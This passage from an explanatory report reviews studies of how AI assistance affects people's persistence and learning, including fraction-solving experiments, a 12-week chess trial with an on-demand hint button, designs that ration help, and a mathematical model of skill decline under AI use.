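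These explanations predict different things. If people's expectations have shifted, former AI users should find the work slower and duller than other people do, even when they are sure they can do it. If they lack self-knowledge, they should misjudge their chances, and a single success might restore their persistence. The skip rates fit both explanations, as well as three others that involve no lasting change in willpower.

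Practice could explain much of the gap in scores, as in the Turkish trial, and some of the skipping, since people tend to skip what they find hard. By the time of the test, the people without AI had just worked out 11 or 12 fraction problems. In both fractions experiments, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one of the practice problems, so someone who had solved it by hand a few minutes earlier had a clear advantage over someone who had copied the answer. Practice explains the reading result less well, because nobody becomes a much better reader in five questions, though people may have learned how to approach that type of question.

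A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, compares the experiments to giving people a reliable reward and then withdrawing it. It argues that the test measured people's reaction to the withdrawal, and that the pretest had shown their real ability. The post says that the chatbot vanished without warning, but the instructions had told people that it would be unavailable for some problems. Its main argument is harder to dismiss, because the people without AI lost only a panel of tips with a few worked examples, which is not much like losing a machine that does the work.

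Other experiments show that people dislike going back to working alone. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, had people do writing tasks such as drafting an email or a performance review. Those who used ChatGPT on one task and then worked alone on the next felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation, or interest in a task for its own sake, fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The boredom might be a passing reaction to losing the tool, or the shift in expectations that Liu and colleagues describe.

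People earned the same few dollars however well they did, so they had little reason to struggle with a problem they could skip. A commenter on a blog post about education research, Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, makes this objection and adds that such participants often take many online studies in a row to earn money. But the stakes were equally low for everyone in the experiments. Low stakes explain why people skipped problems at all, and why the effect might disappear in an important exam, but not why the former AI users skipped more.

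A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe experiments in advance, would test how much pay affects people's willingness to do hard work after using an AI adviser. Some participants get the adviser for a first set of questions. Everyone then chooses between basic questions and longer or harder ones at different rates of pay. If people who had the adviser demand more money to take on the harder work, the extra amount will measure how much patience they lost.

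Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the chatbot away, so their experiments show only that people perform worse, and probably give up sooner, just after a chatbot has been solving problems for them. Even a brief effect would matter to a pupil who uses a chatbot until the exam starts.

### Twelve weeks of chess with a help button

An experiment with chess players tested longer-term effects. Stefanos Poulidis, a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, two of the researchers behind the Turkish trial. They chose chess partly because the AI would stay the same throughout. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that chatbots change too quickly for such a study.

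According to Glessmer, the 216 players belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. For 12 weeks they practised at home on a platform the researchers had built, playing against a computer opponent set to their own level. They received 10 dollars and could earn bonuses of up to 150 dollars.

The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the help players got. At important moments, the platform alerted all players that there was a best move without revealing it. After each player moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. Half the players, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time to see the best move. The platform controlled when the other half got help and never showed them the best move before they moved.

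| Over the 12 weeks | Rationed help | Rationed help plus the button |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance without AI | 64% | 30% |
| Training games played | | 24% fewer |

The players with the button did better during training but learned less than half as much. If both groups started at the same level, those with the button finished about 21 percent below the others (1.30 / 1.64 = 0.79). The gap was still there in follow-up tests some weeks later, so the players were not just reacting to the sudden loss of the tool.

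Part of the loss came from playing fewer games. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would cut a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. The remaining drop, from 49 to 30 percent, would come from learning less in each game. Early games usually teach more than late ones, so playing fewer games probably explains less of the loss than this calculation suggests.

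The fall in games played is also relevant to the worry about willpower. These players had chosen to train, their coaches reminded them to practise and the researchers paid them, but a button that made each game easier led them to play less. In *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, Poulidis reports that many of them felt less accomplishment when they used the button. This fits the theory of learned industriousness, since a player who wins with the computer's moves gets the reward without much of the effort.

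The players understood what was happening. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." But their requests rose from about 5 moves per game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three to four moves. In a survey afterwards, 40 percent of players with the button said they would want no tips at all in future training, which was the most popular choice.

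Players may have used the button more over time because their self-control wore down, or because their opponents got stronger. Players with the button did better in training games. If the platform responded by giving them stronger opponents, they would have faced harder positions each week and needed more help to keep up. The players' own accounts suggest that they gave in to temptation, but a weekly record of their opponents' strength would be better evidence.

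The button held players back much less if they had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Skill didn't protect players, as advanced players overused the button too. In China, similarly, the strongest pupils lost the most. The harm seems to have come from asking for help with positions that were hard but solvable for the player. Asking about positions that were very easy or far too hard made little difference. Players chose when to ask, so this finding is less certain than the overall gap between the groups.

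Poulidis and his colleagues did not compare either group with players who practised for 12 weeks without any AI. According to Glessmer, both groups improved more than club members who took no part in the study. But those members did not have the platform, and they were probably less keen than people who signed up for three months of training. The experiment shows that players learn much more with rationed help than with unlimited help, but not that they learn more than they would with no help.

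### Rationing the help

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why the option of AI help can harm people, although an extra option is normally harmless because they can ignore it. In the model, a junior researcher chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill, but it removes the chance to learn by doing. If quick rewards are tempting, the effort of resisting them can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use AI. That would explain why many chess players wanted no tips at all, rather than rationing their own.

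In the same model, AI can also lead people to acquire more skill, so temptation need not always win.

People who are not tempted by an answer also find it hard to choose when to use AI. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* uses data from 52,000 players on an online chess platform, who were far more likely to ask the AI for feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, and feedback on successes made it worse. This was not a randomised experiment, but the result agrees with Poulidis's finding that a platform can time help better than a learner does.

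Hamsa Bastani suggests making people wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting the number of requests in a session. Her experiment tested neither, since it compared having a button that always worked with having no button. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) offers some evidence about such designs. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two others, one that stayed locked until users had done some work of their own and one that stayed locked for a similar length of time whatever they did.

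People whose chatbot stayed locked until they had done some work reported more effort than people with the ordinary one. The two groups did not differ significantly in frustration, so locking a chatbot may annoy users less than companies fear. Reported effort also did not differ significantly between the two locked versions, so a simple delay may work about as well as a more elaborate rule. But reported effort is a poor substitute for a later test of what people can do alone.

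Poulidis suggests restricting AI help only on problems that are hard but achievable. A chess platform can do this because software can work out the best move and how hard each position is for a given player. This is much harder for essays or legal advice, because no program can measure exactly which paragraphs are hard but achievable for the writer. Glessmer suspects that AI may also do less harm in such subjects, because the learner still has to assess the ideas it offers. But the programmers who had AI write their code learned less, which is a reason to doubt this.

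Any limit on AI help has to work even when people can get unlimited help elsewhere. The chess players could have opened a free chess program on their phones, but their coaches and the bonuses gave them reasons to use the platform properly. A pupil doing homework alone has fewer such reasons. Liu and colleagues therefore regard usage limits, and chatbots that ask questions, as "band-aids". They want developers to train AI systems to value what people will be able to do without them, as a good mentor does. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained this way would keep its users.

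### When delegating feeds on itself

The chess players' growing use of the button is the closest evidence yet for the "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating makes people delegate more. Such a cycle levels off if each round adds less delegation than the one before. For example, handing over one extra task a week might make a person less patient or able, so that they hand over another half a task, then another quarter, and so on, with the total approaching two extra tasks a week. If each task instead led to more than one further task, the person would eventually hand over everything they could.

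Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, explore a similar question mathematically. Their model has three variables. Reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, knowledge is what people have learned, and machine capability is how good AI is. Reasoning and knowledge are on the scale of an IQ test, where 100 is average and the SD is 15. Without AI, the yearly changes are

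change in reasoning = 8.4 − 0.24 × reasoning + 0.12 × knowledge

change in knowledge = 2.1 − 0.16 × knowledge + 0.16 × reasoning.

The minus terms represent fading, and people with more of an ability lose more of it each year. The last term in each line represents the help each ability gives the other, since people use reasoning to learn and what they know helps them reason. The researchers chose the numbers so that a person who scores 100 on both abilities at age 20 would score about 88 for reasoning and 105 for knowledge at 60.

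AI then changes the numbers that multiply reasoning and knowledge. The size of the change depends on *R*, which is machine capability divided by human ability:

share of AI's full influence = *R*⁴ / (*R*⁴ + 1).

AI has about 6 percent of its full influence when machines are half as capable as people, 50 percent when they are equally capable, and 94 percent when machines are twice as capable. Machine capability rises quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on how able people are.

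Suppose AI permanently weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge by a tenth, perhaps because people reason less while they learn. With the model's numbers, knowledge first falls by about 9.1 points. This lowers reasoning, which lowers knowledge again, and each round is slightly less than half as large as the last:

9.1 + 4.3 + 2.1 + 1.0 + … ≈ 17.

Knowledge settles near 87 instead of 105, and reasoning near 79 instead of 88. The loop almost doubles the loss, but it levels off.

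The example holds AI's influence fixed. In the full model, *R* rises as human ability falls, so AI's influence grows and ability falls further. If this feedback is strong enough, the model has a tipping point in machine capability. Below it, people's abilities settle at a lower level, and above it they keep falling.

A tipping point requires an extreme assumption about AI's harm. If AI weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, then at full influence it must reduce that link by at least 1.23 times its normal strength, so that better reasoning leads to less knowledge. If the harm is weaker, the decline levels off, at least over the range of machine capability that the researchers examined.

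In the model, AI can also raise both abilities. The researchers combined a harmful effect, which makes reasoning fade faster, with a helpful one, which makes people better at turning reasoning into knowledge. The table shows the results for one fixed amount of harm, with each effect measured relative to the normal strength of the link it changes.

| Size of the helpful effect relative to the harmful one | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
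|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 1.4 times as large | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 2.4 times as large | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Knowledge and reasoning both decline if the helpful effect is smaller than the harmful one, and both improve if it is more than about 1.9 times as large. In between, people know more but reason less well, like a student who learns a lot from a chatbot's explanations but gets little practice at working things out.

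The researchers also found settings for their equations that make reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in cycles of about 31 years. Reasoning scores in these cycles range from about 9 to 43, far below those of nearly all adults, so the cycles are a feature of the equations and not evidence about people.

The model shows what could happen under different assumptions and is not a forecast. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the size of AI's effects themselves, because no study has followed people's abilities through years of AI use. They set AI's ability at about 54 percent of a human's, based on benchmark scores that newer systems have probably passed. The model also treats everyone as one average person who does not decide how much to delegate. In its feedback loop, AI use affects people's abilities, while in the one Liu and colleagues describe, it affects their patience.

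The model's least secure assumption is that AI use can greatly change a person's general reasoning. Cash and colleagues give reason to doubt this, and the Indian school trial supports it only in part. If AI use hardly changes general reasoning, the model's loop is weak.

Evidence of a runaway loop is lacking so far. The chess players' requests rose from 5 to 11, but that fits a habit that is levelling off as well as one that is speeding up. The earliest AI users among the pupils in China partly recovered, which counts against a runaway loop. But those pupils had teachers and monthly exams to interrupt the cycle, and many adults who use AI at work have nothing comparable.
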